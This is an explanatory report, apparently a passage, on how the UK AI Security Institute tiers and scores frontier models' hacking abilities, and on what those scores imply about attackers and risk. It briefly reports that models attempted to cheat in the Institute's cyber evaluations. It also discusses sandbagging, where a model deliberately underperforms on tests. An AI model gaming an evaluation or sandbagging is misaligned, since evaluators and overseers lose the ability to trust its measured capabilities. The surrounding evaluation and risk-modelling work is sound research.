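The newer set distinguishes strong models much better because more than a third of its tasks are above apprentice level. The expert tier still has only eight tasks, so each counts for 12.5 percentage points of that tier's score. In May 2026, UK AISI also had only six tasks that it expected to take an expert eight hours or more.

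The comparison set has 11 fewer non-expert tasks than the 2024 test. The Institute must have left out some of the old tasks or moved them to another tier, and it doesn't say which in its post. Models tested on the same 70 tasks can still be compared, but comparing a tier score published in 2024 with one from 2026 is riskier because the tier may contain quite different tasks.

It is also unclear whether reviewers still give each task a profile. The July post doesn't mention the nine domains. It describes the suite in terms of vulnerability research and exploitation, reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography, which are close to the usual categories in hacking competitions. AISI assigns each flag in its cyber ranges one level "based on complexity". Complexity isn't quite the same as skill, since a task with 20 easy steps is complex but may not need an expert.

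The Institute commissioned its own challenges before it began adapting public ones. Ghanem said this was because it knew better than competition organisers would which risks it wanted to test. Public challenges were still useful because hundreds of people might already have tried them. By February 2025, the Institute was moving most of its commissioning from single challenges to cyber ranges. Outside companies help with these ranges, and a brochure from the security firm SpecterOps (2026) quotes the Institute thanking the firm for designing and building some.

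Some of the software behind the tests is available in *Inspect Cyber*, the AI Security Institute's open-source package for building hacking challenges and running AI agents on them. A developer writes one configuration file for the challenge and another for the machines it needs, and can then easily make variants with different instructions or tools. The package also encourages developers to check that a challenge can be solved, which catches broken challenges but doesn't show how hard the working ones are.

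The package's documentation includes example challenges, but the release did not include AISI's own suite. AISI has good reasons to keep the suite private. Models could learn published tasks in training, and AISI withholds details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse. It could still publish the rule that turns a profile into a tier, the number of tasks with each profile, or a figure for agreement between raters.

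## How models are scored in each tier, and the results since 2023

After reviewers assign a challenge to a tier, the Institute runs a model on it several times and counts the captured flags. It then combines the counts for all the challenges in the tier into one percentage. The same model can get very different percentages depending on how the Institute combines the attempts and how many tokens it allows per attempt.

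### From single attempts to a tier score

The Institute's usual figure is the average success rate. AISI set out the calculation in an appendix to its trends report:

1. For each task, divide the number of successful attempts by the number of attempts. Three flags in ten attempts give 0.3.
2. Take the mean of these task rates over the whole tier.
3. To estimate the uncertainty, take the standard deviation of the task rates and divide it by the square root of the number of tasks. The result is the standard error.

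The July 2026 comparison set has eight expert tasks. Suppose a model makes five attempts at each, with these invented results:

| Expert task | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in five attempts | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Success rate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The mean is 5.8 ÷ 8, or 72.5%. The standard deviation of the eight rates is about 0.37, so the standard error is 0.37 ÷ √8, or about 13 percentage points. A common rough range, two standard errors either side of the mean, runs from 46% to 99%.

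Each task is worth 12.5 points, so the score would rise to 85% if the Institute replaced task H with one the model always solved, even though the model would be the same.

More attempts per task would barely reduce this standard error. A hundred attempts would give a very precise solve rate for each of the eight tasks, but those rates would still differ from each other about as much. As US AISI and UK AISI explained in 2024, the error mainly reflects how the result might have changed with a different sample of tasks. Halving the error takes about four times as many tasks.

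The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. If three of the eight tasks depended on the same cryptographic trick, a model that could use it would do better on all three, and the uncertainty would be larger than the formula's estimate.

The formula is least useful when a model fails everything. GPT-4o solved none of the 14 apprentice tasks in the 2024 joint test. Because its success rate on every task was zero, its standard error was also zero, which wrongly suggests that the result was certain. A model able to solve 19% of all such tasks would fail all 14 in a random sample about one time in twenty.

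The error bars can overstate the uncertainty in comparisons between models. When two models attempt the same eight tasks, much of the variation between tasks cancels out. A model that does slightly better on every task is probably stronger at this kind of work, even if the error bars overlap.

A captured flag is evidence of hacking skill only if someone has checked how the model got it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that models attempted to cheat in all of the Institute's cyber capability evaluations. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for its published evaluations, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated the results. In a tier of eight tasks, a shortcut that reviewers missed on one task could raise a model's score by as much as 12.5 percentage points.

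### Average success and pass@k

The 2024 joint tests used a different measure, pass@10, which is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a pass@10 of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Its pass@5 is about 67%.

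That is the most that an average of 20% can be expected to produce. The average could also come from a tier in which the model always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest. Extra attempts would then make no difference, so pass@10 would also be 20%. Most real tiers are probably somewhere in between, with some tasks a model always solves, some it never solves and some it solves only on some attempts.

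US AISI and UK AISI chose pass@10 because a user can often tell easily whether an attempt has worked, and can keep trying until one does. This reasoning fits hacking puzzles, where a wrong flag carries no penalty. It fits less well where a failed attempt locks an account or alerts a defender, and the average success rate is the safer measure in those cases.

By this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 technical non-expert tasks and 36% of the 14 apprentice tasks. An earlier version of the same model solved 82% and 29%, and GPT-4o solved 52% and 0%. The two Claude versions' apprentice scores differ by one task.

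These figures can't be compared directly with the averages the Institute published later. Solving 36% of 14 tasks means solving five. The model's average success rate was under 4% if it found each of those five flags only once in ten attempts, and 36% if it found them every time. For the non-expert tier, the average could similarly be anywhere from 9% to 90%. Narrowing these ranges would require the results of the individual attempts, but the report on the joint test gives only the pass@10 totals.

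Comparison is difficult for other reasons too. In 2024 the testers limited each attempt by the number of messages the model could send rather than by tokens, and the set of tasks has changed a great deal since. They also tuned the scaffold mainly for the two Claude models and warned that small differences between models could come from this tuning, so GPT-4o might have done somewhat better with a scaffold tuned for it.

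### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The table gives the main published results for the tiers. Most come from the Institute's own publications, but three of the expert scores come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a news summary of an Institute post from spring 2026.

| Model and date | Tier | Score | Metric | Cap per attempt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
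| Best model, late 2023 | Apprentice | Under 9% | Average, 10 attempts | Not stated | AISI, trends report |
| Best model, early 2024 | Apprentice | Just over 10% | Average, 10 attempts | Not stated | AISI, trends report |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | Technical non-expert | 90% of 29 tasks | Pass@10 | Number of messages | US AISI and UK AISI |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | Apprentice | 36% of 14 tasks | Pass@10 | Number of messages | US AISI and UK AISI |
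| Every model before April 2025 | Expert | No task solved | Not stated | Not stated | AISI, Mythos Preview post |
| Best models, 2025 | Apprentice | 50% | Average, 10 attempts | Not stated | AISI, trends report |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Expert | 73% | Average, 5 attempts | 50 million tokens | AISI, Mythos Preview post |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | Expert | 68.6% | Average | Not stated | Digital Watch |
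| GPT-5.4, spring 2026 | Expert | 52.4% | Average | Not stated | Digital Watch |
| Claude Opus 4.7, spring 2026 | Expert | 48.6% | Average | Not stated | Digital Watch |

The cap for the trends report's apprentice scores was probably 2.5 million tokens, since AISI gave that figure in a later chart of the two lower tiers. That chart covers models from November 2022 onward.

Models have improved very quickly. In the apprentice tier, the best average score rose from under 9% to 50% in about two years. Expert-tier results rose from no solved tasks to roughly 70% in about one year. No plausible scoring error could account for increases this large.

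The two tiers are much harder to compare with each other. The 50% score on apprentice tasks in 2025 and the 73% score on expert tasks in 2026 came from different models, and the expert score was measured with a cap of 50 million tokens, probably 20 times the cap for the apprentice score. The higher expert score therefore doesn't mean that expert tasks had become easier than apprentice tasks. The Institute's chart of the two upper tiers at 50 million tokens starts with models from August 2025, so the finding that no model could solve an expert task before April 2025 probably comes from tests with smaller caps. Older models made poor use of extra tokens, so a larger cap might not have helped them much.

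Two features of the trends report affect how fast progress appears. Its charts follow the best model so far, which can make progress look faster than it was because the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be a slightly lucky one. The charts also date each model by its first release, but the Institute tested later versions of some models from before 2025. If those versions were better, the early scores are too high and the rise since then looks smaller than it was.

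Mythos Preview appears twice in the table, with scores more than four points apart. The reason is unclear, but the Institute may have changed the tasks, repeated the runs or tested a different version of the model. It did receive a newer version that spring, but that version performed better than the first, so it is unlikely to explain a lower score.

The full suite probably has more expert tasks than the eight in the comparison set, perhaps about 21. With eight tasks and five attempts at each, every score would be a multiple of 2.5 points, so a score of 68.6% would be impossible. Assuming five attempts at each task, 21 is the smallest number of tasks that could produce all three of the decimal scores. With the spread from the worked example, 21 tasks would give a standard error of about 8 points instead of 13. A four-point difference between two scores for the same model is well within that.

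A newer model can also have a higher average score in a tier than its predecessor but do worse on some tasks. In July 2026, AISI reported that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests.

### Open-weight models and the lag behind the frontier

The leading models in the table are closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer's service. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. The developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it, and users can often remove its safeguards. Defenders therefore have until open-weight models catch up to prepare.

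UK AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by matching each open model with closed models that had similar scores and comparing their release dates. It used the 70-task comparison set, with five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well in all four tiers as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. After including results from simulated network attacks, where GLM-5.2 was further behind, UK AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

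Each open model still matched the same closed models when the Institute repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and all 96 tasks, so the matches didn't depend on the small token cap. The Institute did little to tune its setup for the open models, so these results may slightly understate how good they are.

The lag in months between open and closed models isn't necessarily steady, because it depends on when closed developers release new models. By July 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were already far ahead of the models that GLM-5.2 had matched. UK AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would make the same jumps.

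The Institute and its American counterpart jointly tested the next candidate, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only some of their tests and published no tier scores. Their main result, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), comes from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University in which models try to exploit 41 known weaknesses in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

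Kimi K3's 32% is not comparable to a tier score, because ExploitBench evidently gives credit for intermediate steps, while a capture-the-flag challenge gives credit only for the flag. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, which is to make the target run code of the attacker's choice, so it would have scored zero if the flag had been behind that stage. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 weaknesses.

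Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the lag had "broadly held" while open models had become more capable. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag was again four or five months. However, the comparison uses three new cyber ranges instead of the tiers.

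### How tokens and scaffolds move a score

A token budget limits test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a task. In March 2026, UK AISI found that success rates on its hacking tasks rise roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points.

The Institute gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points on average. At that rate, moving from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million would add about 23 points. This is only an illustration, and the gain varies between models and tasks, but it shows roughly how much the token cap can affect a tier score.

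By the same arithmetic, the number of tokens needed rises quickly as results improve. This model would need about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt to get from 30% to 60%, if the pattern held that far.

In the March tests, models solved about 8% of the Institute's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The Institute has since found that the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a skilled person would take. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A cap of 2.5 million tokens therefore stops models on the longest tasks first, and many of those are presumably in the upper tiers.

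A tester can also use 50 million tokens for one long attempt or split them into 20 attempts of 2.5 million each. Several short attempts help when a model tends to make mistakes early and needs to start again. But if the solution takes 10 million tokens of continuous work, every short attempt ends before the model reaches it, so a high pass@k under a small cap can't replace testing with a larger cap.

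Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the gap between their scores depends on the token cap. Suppose an old model scores 20% with a small cap and 25% with a large one, while a new model scores 30% and 55%. The new model leads by 10 points with the small cap and by 30 with the large one. AISI concluded that small caps can understate both individual models' abilities and progress at the frontier.

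Extra compute doesn't help on every task. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work. Hacking is a good example because a model can test whether an exploit works and, with plenty of tokens, try something else if it fails.

A better scaffold can have much the same effect as a larger token budget. The improved scaffold in the trends report reached the same success rate with about an eighth of the tokens, which is equivalent to about three doublings of the budget. The changes were fairly ordinary. AISI says staff revised the model's command-line tool, added material such as known attack patterns to its instructions, and reorganised the agent to handle long tasks better.

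The gain of nearly 10 points in success rate could be smaller on new tasks. According to the main text of the trends report, the gain was on the development set, the practice tasks that staff used while making their changes, so the scaffold may have suited those tasks in particular. However, the caption of the accompanying chart seems to treat the practice tasks as separate from the ones in the chart.

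The benefit of a larger token budget also depends on the scaffold. A model can keep only a limited amount of text in view at once, far less than 50 million tokens. For its March tests, UK AISI added a compaction tool, which let models keep track of more of their earlier work within that limit. Without such a tool, a model could easily spend a large budget repeating itself. UK AISI said it couldn't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

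### What "expert level" means when the score depends on spending

People could reasonably call a model "expert-level" when it has solved one expert task once, as the first model did in 2025, when it can solve most expert tasks given ten attempts, or when it succeeds on most attempts, as Mythos Preview did a year later. The published results include no pass mark, and a model could meet any of these standards with 50 million tokens but miss it with 2.5 million.

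The comparison with people is also uneven. The model stops when it uses up a fixed budget, but the tiers are defined by who could solve a task, with no limit on how long they may take. A practitioner who failed a challenge in an afternoon might solve it after a week of reading, and it's unclear from the definitions whether that would make it a practitioner task.

A large token budget costs little for a single challenge. UK AISI reported that runs with the 50-million-token cap cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. RAND's lowest level of attacker, an amateur with up to $1,000 to spend, could pay for about a hundred average runs. An attacker who cares about one target has little reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens, so the score with the larger budget better indicates what they could get from the model.

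An attacker with thousands of targets has to consider cost. Irregular, the security firm that worked with the Institute on the March tests, proposed measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs $10 and one in five succeeds, each success costs $50. Cost per success is high when the token budget is very small, because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

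Models with similar tier scores can differ widely in cost. UK AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much, though their scores were comparable. Tier scores don't measure this difference, which makes DeepSeek V4-Pro far cheaper to use against many targets. The costs are estimates based on the developers' advertised prices, and real costs may differ.

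AISI now recommends reporting a curve that shows the score at each token budget. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the last score is a lower bound on what the model can do. If it has levelled off, a low score is better evidence that the model lacks the skill, at least with that scaffold. The Institute is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for its tests by checking whether more tokens still let a model solve harder tasks.

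Such curves provide little information about the strongest models. UK AISI reported in May 2026 that some had success rates near 100% on its longest narrow tasks, even with 2.5 million tokens. The newest results, including those from its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, come from cyber ranges rather than the tiers.

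## The argument from a solved tier to an attacker's abilities

The Institute's practitioner tier names ransomware developers. When a model solves most practitioner tasks, it is tempting to conclude that the model gives its users a ransomware developer's abilities. That conclusion needs five premises besides the score:

1. The label is right, so a person really would need a practitioner's skill to solve these tasks.
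2. The tasks are a fair sample of what the attacker does.
3. A model that solves them has the skill a human solver would have.
4. The user can draw that skill out of the model and use it on a target of their choice.
5. Skill is what holds the attacker back, and not money, access, infrastructure or willingness.

Any of these can fail even if the others hold. A label is an expert's forecast, and the Institute has published no test of whether apprentices can solve the apprentice tasks. The sample of tasks may also leave out much of the attacker's work. For example, a ransomware developer has to hide code from antivirus software and manage the keys that unlock victims' files, but a puzzle about a login page doesn't test those skills.

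The inference from solving tasks to having broader skill is easy to overlook because it works fairly well for people. Someone who can reverse-engineer a deliberately obscured program has usually spent years around computers and picked up many other skills, which is why employers set puzzles in job interviews. A model learned differently, so it may solve the same task without having those other skills.

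The user then has to get past the developer's safeguards, set up a scaffold and pay for tokens. Even then, a gang that has good hackers but can't launder its money gains little from more hacking ability.

An argument can be weak even if each of its five premises is plausible. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% each, it is about 59%. These percentages are invented for illustration. If a premise is false, the conclusion could still be true for another reason.

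### What replacement and uplift each require

Replacement and uplift depend on the premises in different ways:

| Premise | For replacement | For uplift |
|---|---|---|
| The label is right | Needed to say whose work the model does | Needed to say whom the user now matches |
| The tasks sample the attacker's work | Must cover the whole job, including how the steps connect | Need only cover the part the user can't do |
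| The model has a human solver's skill | Needed in full, since nobody fills the gaps | Partial skill may be enough |
| The user can draw it out | Someone has to launch the agent and get past any safeguards | The user must also ask useful questions and notice wrong answers |
| Skill is what holds the attacker back | Needed, unless the model can also obtain money, infrastructure and access | Needed for this particular user |

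A tier score is closer to evidence that a model can replace an attacker than that it can help one, because the model works alone in the test. But replacing an attacker also takes more ability. A model that can do nine of an attack's ten steps hasn't replaced anyone if the attack stops at the tenth, though it might be extremely useful to a person who can do that last step.

If a free scanning tool already finds a flaw, a model that also finds it gives the user little uplift, even if the task is in a high tier.

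### Why a failure can prove more than a success

If an attack requires a certain skill, a model without that skill can't carry out the attack alone. Having the skill may still not be enough, because the attack may require many other things as well. Tests of single skills are therefore better at ruling attacks out than at showing that a model can carry them out.

A model's failure is convincing only if the attack depends on the tested skill and the testers gave the model a fair chance. No one needs to know how the attacker would find victims or collect the money. Failure also doesn't rule out other kinds of help, since a model that fails every hacking puzzle might still write excellent phishing emails.

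"Failure" has to mean that the model almost never succeeds. A model that solves a task on 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts, and one success may be all an attacker needs. A model that always fails alone may still succeed when a person supplies the missing step, so solo failures are stronger evidence that a model can't replace a human attacker than that it can't help one.

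### A safety argument built on failure

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out in detail how a developer could argue from failed tests to low risk. They worked at the Institute and at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use, and the nuclear and aviation industries have long relied on them. The template is for an "inability" argument, in which the model is acceptable because it couldn't help attackers enough even without safeguards. It has four main steps:

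1. List the ways the model could contribute to harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One example is helping a technical non-expert find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure.
2. Test at least the easiest of these, meaning the ones that call for the least sophisticated abilities. If the model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones.
3. Choose proxy tasks, which stand in for the real activity, and work out what score would match a more skilled attacker. The template uses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them.
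4. Show that the model stays below that score, whether it works alone, with some human help or in the hands of test users.

The template's appendix defines technical non-experts and apprentices in almost the same words that the Institute's glossary later used for tasks. But it also limits both groups to $1,000 and several weeks per operation, which the glossary does not. People understandably read a task tier as a claim about attackers, since the template uses the same tiers to classify attackers.

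Goemans and colleagues define uplift as raising an attacker to the equivalent of a higher tier. By that definition, a tool that let an apprentice attack fifty companies a week instead of one would give no uplift if the attacks were no more skilful. They acknowledge this gap and call for a framework that also covers larger and more frequent attacks.

### When the safety argument works

The argument is strongest when the proxy tasks are easier than the real attack. A puzzle contains a flaw planted for the solver to find, and usually nobody is defending the system. A model that can't break into a system under those conditions is unlikely to break into a similar one that has defenders and may have no flaw.

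A model's failure on a set of tasks is much weaker evidence of safety when the tasks are harder than the attack. A model that fails an expert-level cryptography puzzle might still help criminals who get in with stolen passwords. A developer could make a model look safe by choosing tasks it does badly on, and Goemans and colleagues list this among the ways a safety case could fail. They want evidence that the tasks predict real proficiency, ideally from experiments showing how non-experts and apprentices perform with only an internet search. Without such baselines, nobody knows what score would show that a model can raise a non-expert to apprentice level.

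The other condition is good elicitation, getting the best performance the model can give. How much effort this takes depends on the attacker. A few prompts and a standard scaffold may be enough to match what an amateur could do, but a state could train the model further on its own private collection of vulnerabilities, which the testers don't have. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold low enough to leave a margin for this. They also discuss sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, but in 2024 they thought models were very unlikely to be capable of it.

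For the strongest models, the inability argument no longer works on the Institute's narrow tasks. Claude Mythos Preview solved most expert tasks in April 2026, a result far above any score that would separate a non-expert from an apprentice. Its developer would need a different kind of argument, such as that safeguards prevent misuse. But the failure of the inability argument doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because proving that would also require the five premises.

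### Adoption and harm

A model with all of an attacker's skills does no damage unless attackers use it. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that capability tests miss most of what determines risk. Risk assessors normally ask what could go wrong, how often it would happen and how bad it would be. A hacking benchmark identifies something that could go wrong but doesn't measure how bad it would be. It provides some evidence of how often it would happen, because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works.

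Attackers might adopt an AI tool because it cuts costs, lets them attack more victims at once, needs little expertise or helps them avoid detection. The harm depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many new attackers it brings in.

Phishing is the main example. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write fluent emails for almost nothing. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web domains. If losing free domains reduced phishing that much, the difficulty of writing emails probably wasn't what limited it.

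This is good evidence that an impressive ability can leave attackers' main constraint in place, but it is fairly narrow. Counts of attacks don't show whether each attack became more convincing, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda mention that adoption might simply be gradual. The figures also come from a time when criminals had chatbots but not agents that could carry out an attack.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's own test shows how far a score and a risk judgement can diverge. They wrote 100 innocently phrased requests for help with small technical jobs that an attacker might need done. The three models they tested complied at least 90% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 correctly answered just over half of the requests, and Gemini 1.5 Pro a third. Lukošiūtė and Swanda nevertheless judged the risk only moderate, because the help sped up known techniques without letting complete novices carry out whole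 attacks. Current models would surely do much better on these requests, and applying the same framework now might lead to a different judgement.

### A tier score as an early warning

The best reply is that a tier score is meant as an early warning, not an estimate of risk. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will take up, and an ability that seems useless today may become useful when prices or defences change, so it makes sense to track many abilities and notice when models acquire them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss this argument as an objection to their own framework. They accept that the framework is probably missing important factors, but answer that researchers and defenders have limited time and still need to set priorities.

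Both sides seem right about different decisions. The score is useful as a warning because the Institute can often test a model before its release, while crime figures arrive after the harm. It can serve as a warning even if skill isn't the bottleneck, as long as models acquire a skill before attackers make much use of it, which gives defenders time to find out whether the skill matters. Deciding how much to spend on defence, or whether to hold a model back, requires an estimate of harm, which the score doesn't provide.

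The score would work just as well as an early warning if the Institute numbered its tiers from one to four and named no attackers. Anyone who defends the score as an early warning has therefore given up the claim that it shows which attackers' abilities the model provides.

### One score and two bottlenecks

A hypothetical example shows how much the bottleneck matters. Suppose a model solves 80% of practitioner tasks, and any criminal group using it can break into 90% of its targets. Two populations each contain 100 groups, and each group attacks ten companies a year. To profit, a group must break in and then collect the ransom, which fails if the victim refuses to pay or the police seize the money. Each success costs the victim $50,000.

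| | Skill is the bottleneck | Collecting the money is the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of breaking in, without the model | 5% | 80% |
| Chance of collecting after a break-in | 80% | 5% |
| Chance that an attack succeeds, without the model | 4% | 4% |
| Chance of breaking in, with the model | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that an attack succeeds, with the model | 72% | 4.5% |
| Yearly harm, without the model | $2 million | $2 million |
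| Yearly harm, with the model | $36 million | $2.25 million |

Both columns have the same tier score and the same harm without the model. The model multiplies that harm by 18 in one column and increases it by an eighth in the other.

The groups that struggle to collect might still gain if the model saved them enough labour to attack twenty companies a year instead of ten. The harm would then double to $4.5 million, but a tier score doesn't measure how much labour a model saves.

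### SaferAI's nine risk models

Researchers have built more detailed versions of this calculation that use test results as one input. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack for the research group SaferAI, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They calculated each risk as:

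expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success

The researchers divided an attack into steps, such as getting in and moving through the network, and assumed that the attacker must complete all of them. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, given success at the one before.

The test results came from two public benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked cybersecurity experts to imagine a model that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. The experts then estimated each part of the formula for attackers with access to that model.

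With this method, experts still use judgement to draw conclusions about attackers from puzzles, but they judge each factor separately, so other people can see where they disagree. The nine experts varied much more in their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, than in their estimates of success rates. For quantities, the disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, but it also suggests that experts are less sure how many people would attack than how well the attacks would go. The tiers grade skill, so they provide even less information about the number of attackers.

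Modelled risk was higher in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers used the best AI available in late 2025. No single factor accounted for most of the increase. AI did not consistently help less capable attackers more than capable ones, which counts against the common assumption that novices gain most.

This evidence is weak, however. The human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts. In the scenario both groups estimated, the simulated experts gave similar success rates, but their estimates of some quantities were up to 70% lower. The benchmarks also contain no social engineering, so the estimates for phishing are based on a model's ability to solve unrelated puzzles. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

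### GovAI's model of computer worms

A narrower model can support a stronger argument about the bottleneck. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) studies worms that destroy or lock data. A worm is malicious software that spreads between computers by itself. The paper estimates that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, both after their release in 2017.

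Halstead and Righetti of GovAI think the hardest part of building such a worm is what they call an elite exploit. This kind of exploit needs no action by the victim, lets the attacker run any code with an administrator's powers, and works on more than 10 million systems. A leak in April 2017 was close to a test of this view. A group called the Shadow Brokers released exploits like this that it had stolen from the US National Security Agency, and North Korea and Russia used them in WannaCry and NotPetya within about two months.

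The leak shows that elite exploits were scarce even for states. North Korea and Russia may have been unable to write them, or may have had some and preferred to save them for spying. Halstead and Righetti aren't sure which explanation is right. If the states were saving their exploits, the leak helped by letting them attack without using those up, rather than by making up for a lack of skill.

Their model multiplies each type of attacker's capability by its willingness to attack. If p₁ to p₅ are the resulting probabilities for five types, from hobbyists to the most capable states, then:

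chance of at least one attack in a year = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Multiplying this by the damage from an attack gives the expected harm. These are the two authors' own estimates of capability before any AI uplift, assuming a year of effort:

| Attacker | Chance of being able to write an elite exploit | Chance of being able to do the rest, given the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | About 0% | 1% |
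| Individual professional hacker | 0.1% | 8% |
| Ten experienced hackers | 6% | 33% |
| 100 state hackers | 33% | 100% |
| 1,000 state hackers | 95% | 100% |

For the individual professional, multiplying the two chances gives 0.008%. If AI raised the chance of writing the exploit to 25% and helped with nothing else, the product would be 2%, 250 times higher. So the exploit seems to be the main bottleneck, but 2% is still low because most individual professionals couldn't build the rest of the worm. A test of exploit writing alone wouldn't measure this second obstacle.

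Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records. They asked about a scenario in which a study finds that AI enables a quarter of individual professional hackers to write elite exploits within three months, and anyone can download the AI without safeguards. The median expert gave a 41% chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, about 3.5 times the figure without the new ability. The median forecaster gave 15%, three times the figure without it. Only eight experts and 13 forecasters answered, so the finding that the risk rises is more reliable than the exact numbers.

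The scenario is based on what people achieve with a model, so it assumes that users can get the model to use the skill. No tier score could show that the condition had been met, but a high score for exploit writing would be a good reason to run the study.

The survey also predates the jump in exploit writing that came with Claude Mythos. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws in several hundred attempts, and Mythos produced 181. Halstead and Righetti found it difficult to rule out that a Mythos-level model would meet their condition if anyone could download it without safeguards. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Institute found comparable to Claude Mythos 5 on its cyber ranges, have been public since November 2026.

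### How companies define their thresholds

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that set out which abilities would require stronger safeguards. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, the cyber thresholds are mostly based on uplift, where a model significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and replacement, where a model carries out a whole attack without human help.

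The table shows some of the thresholds as they stood in February 2026, with an assessment of what a tier score could contribute to each:

| Company | Threshold | Attacker described | What a tier score contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Material help, beyond public tools, with finding valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | Moderately skilled, for example with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking | Shows whether the model has relevant skill, but not whether this person could use it |
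| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | None | Some evidence on exploits, less on long intrusions |
| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | None | One input to an estimate of harm |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network from start to finish | None, since the model acts alone | A low score counts against it, but a high score leaves open whether the model can link the steps |
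| Meta, Cyber 3 | Widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams | None | Almost nothing |

Anthropic's entry may be out of date, because Halstead and Righetti note that its 2026 safety policy doesn't include cyber risk.

Words such as "significant" and "material" leave the companies a lot of discretion. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have to judge how much uplift is acceptable, and that it is still unclear how test performance translates into risk. It also points out that the frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who may be able to do the most harm.

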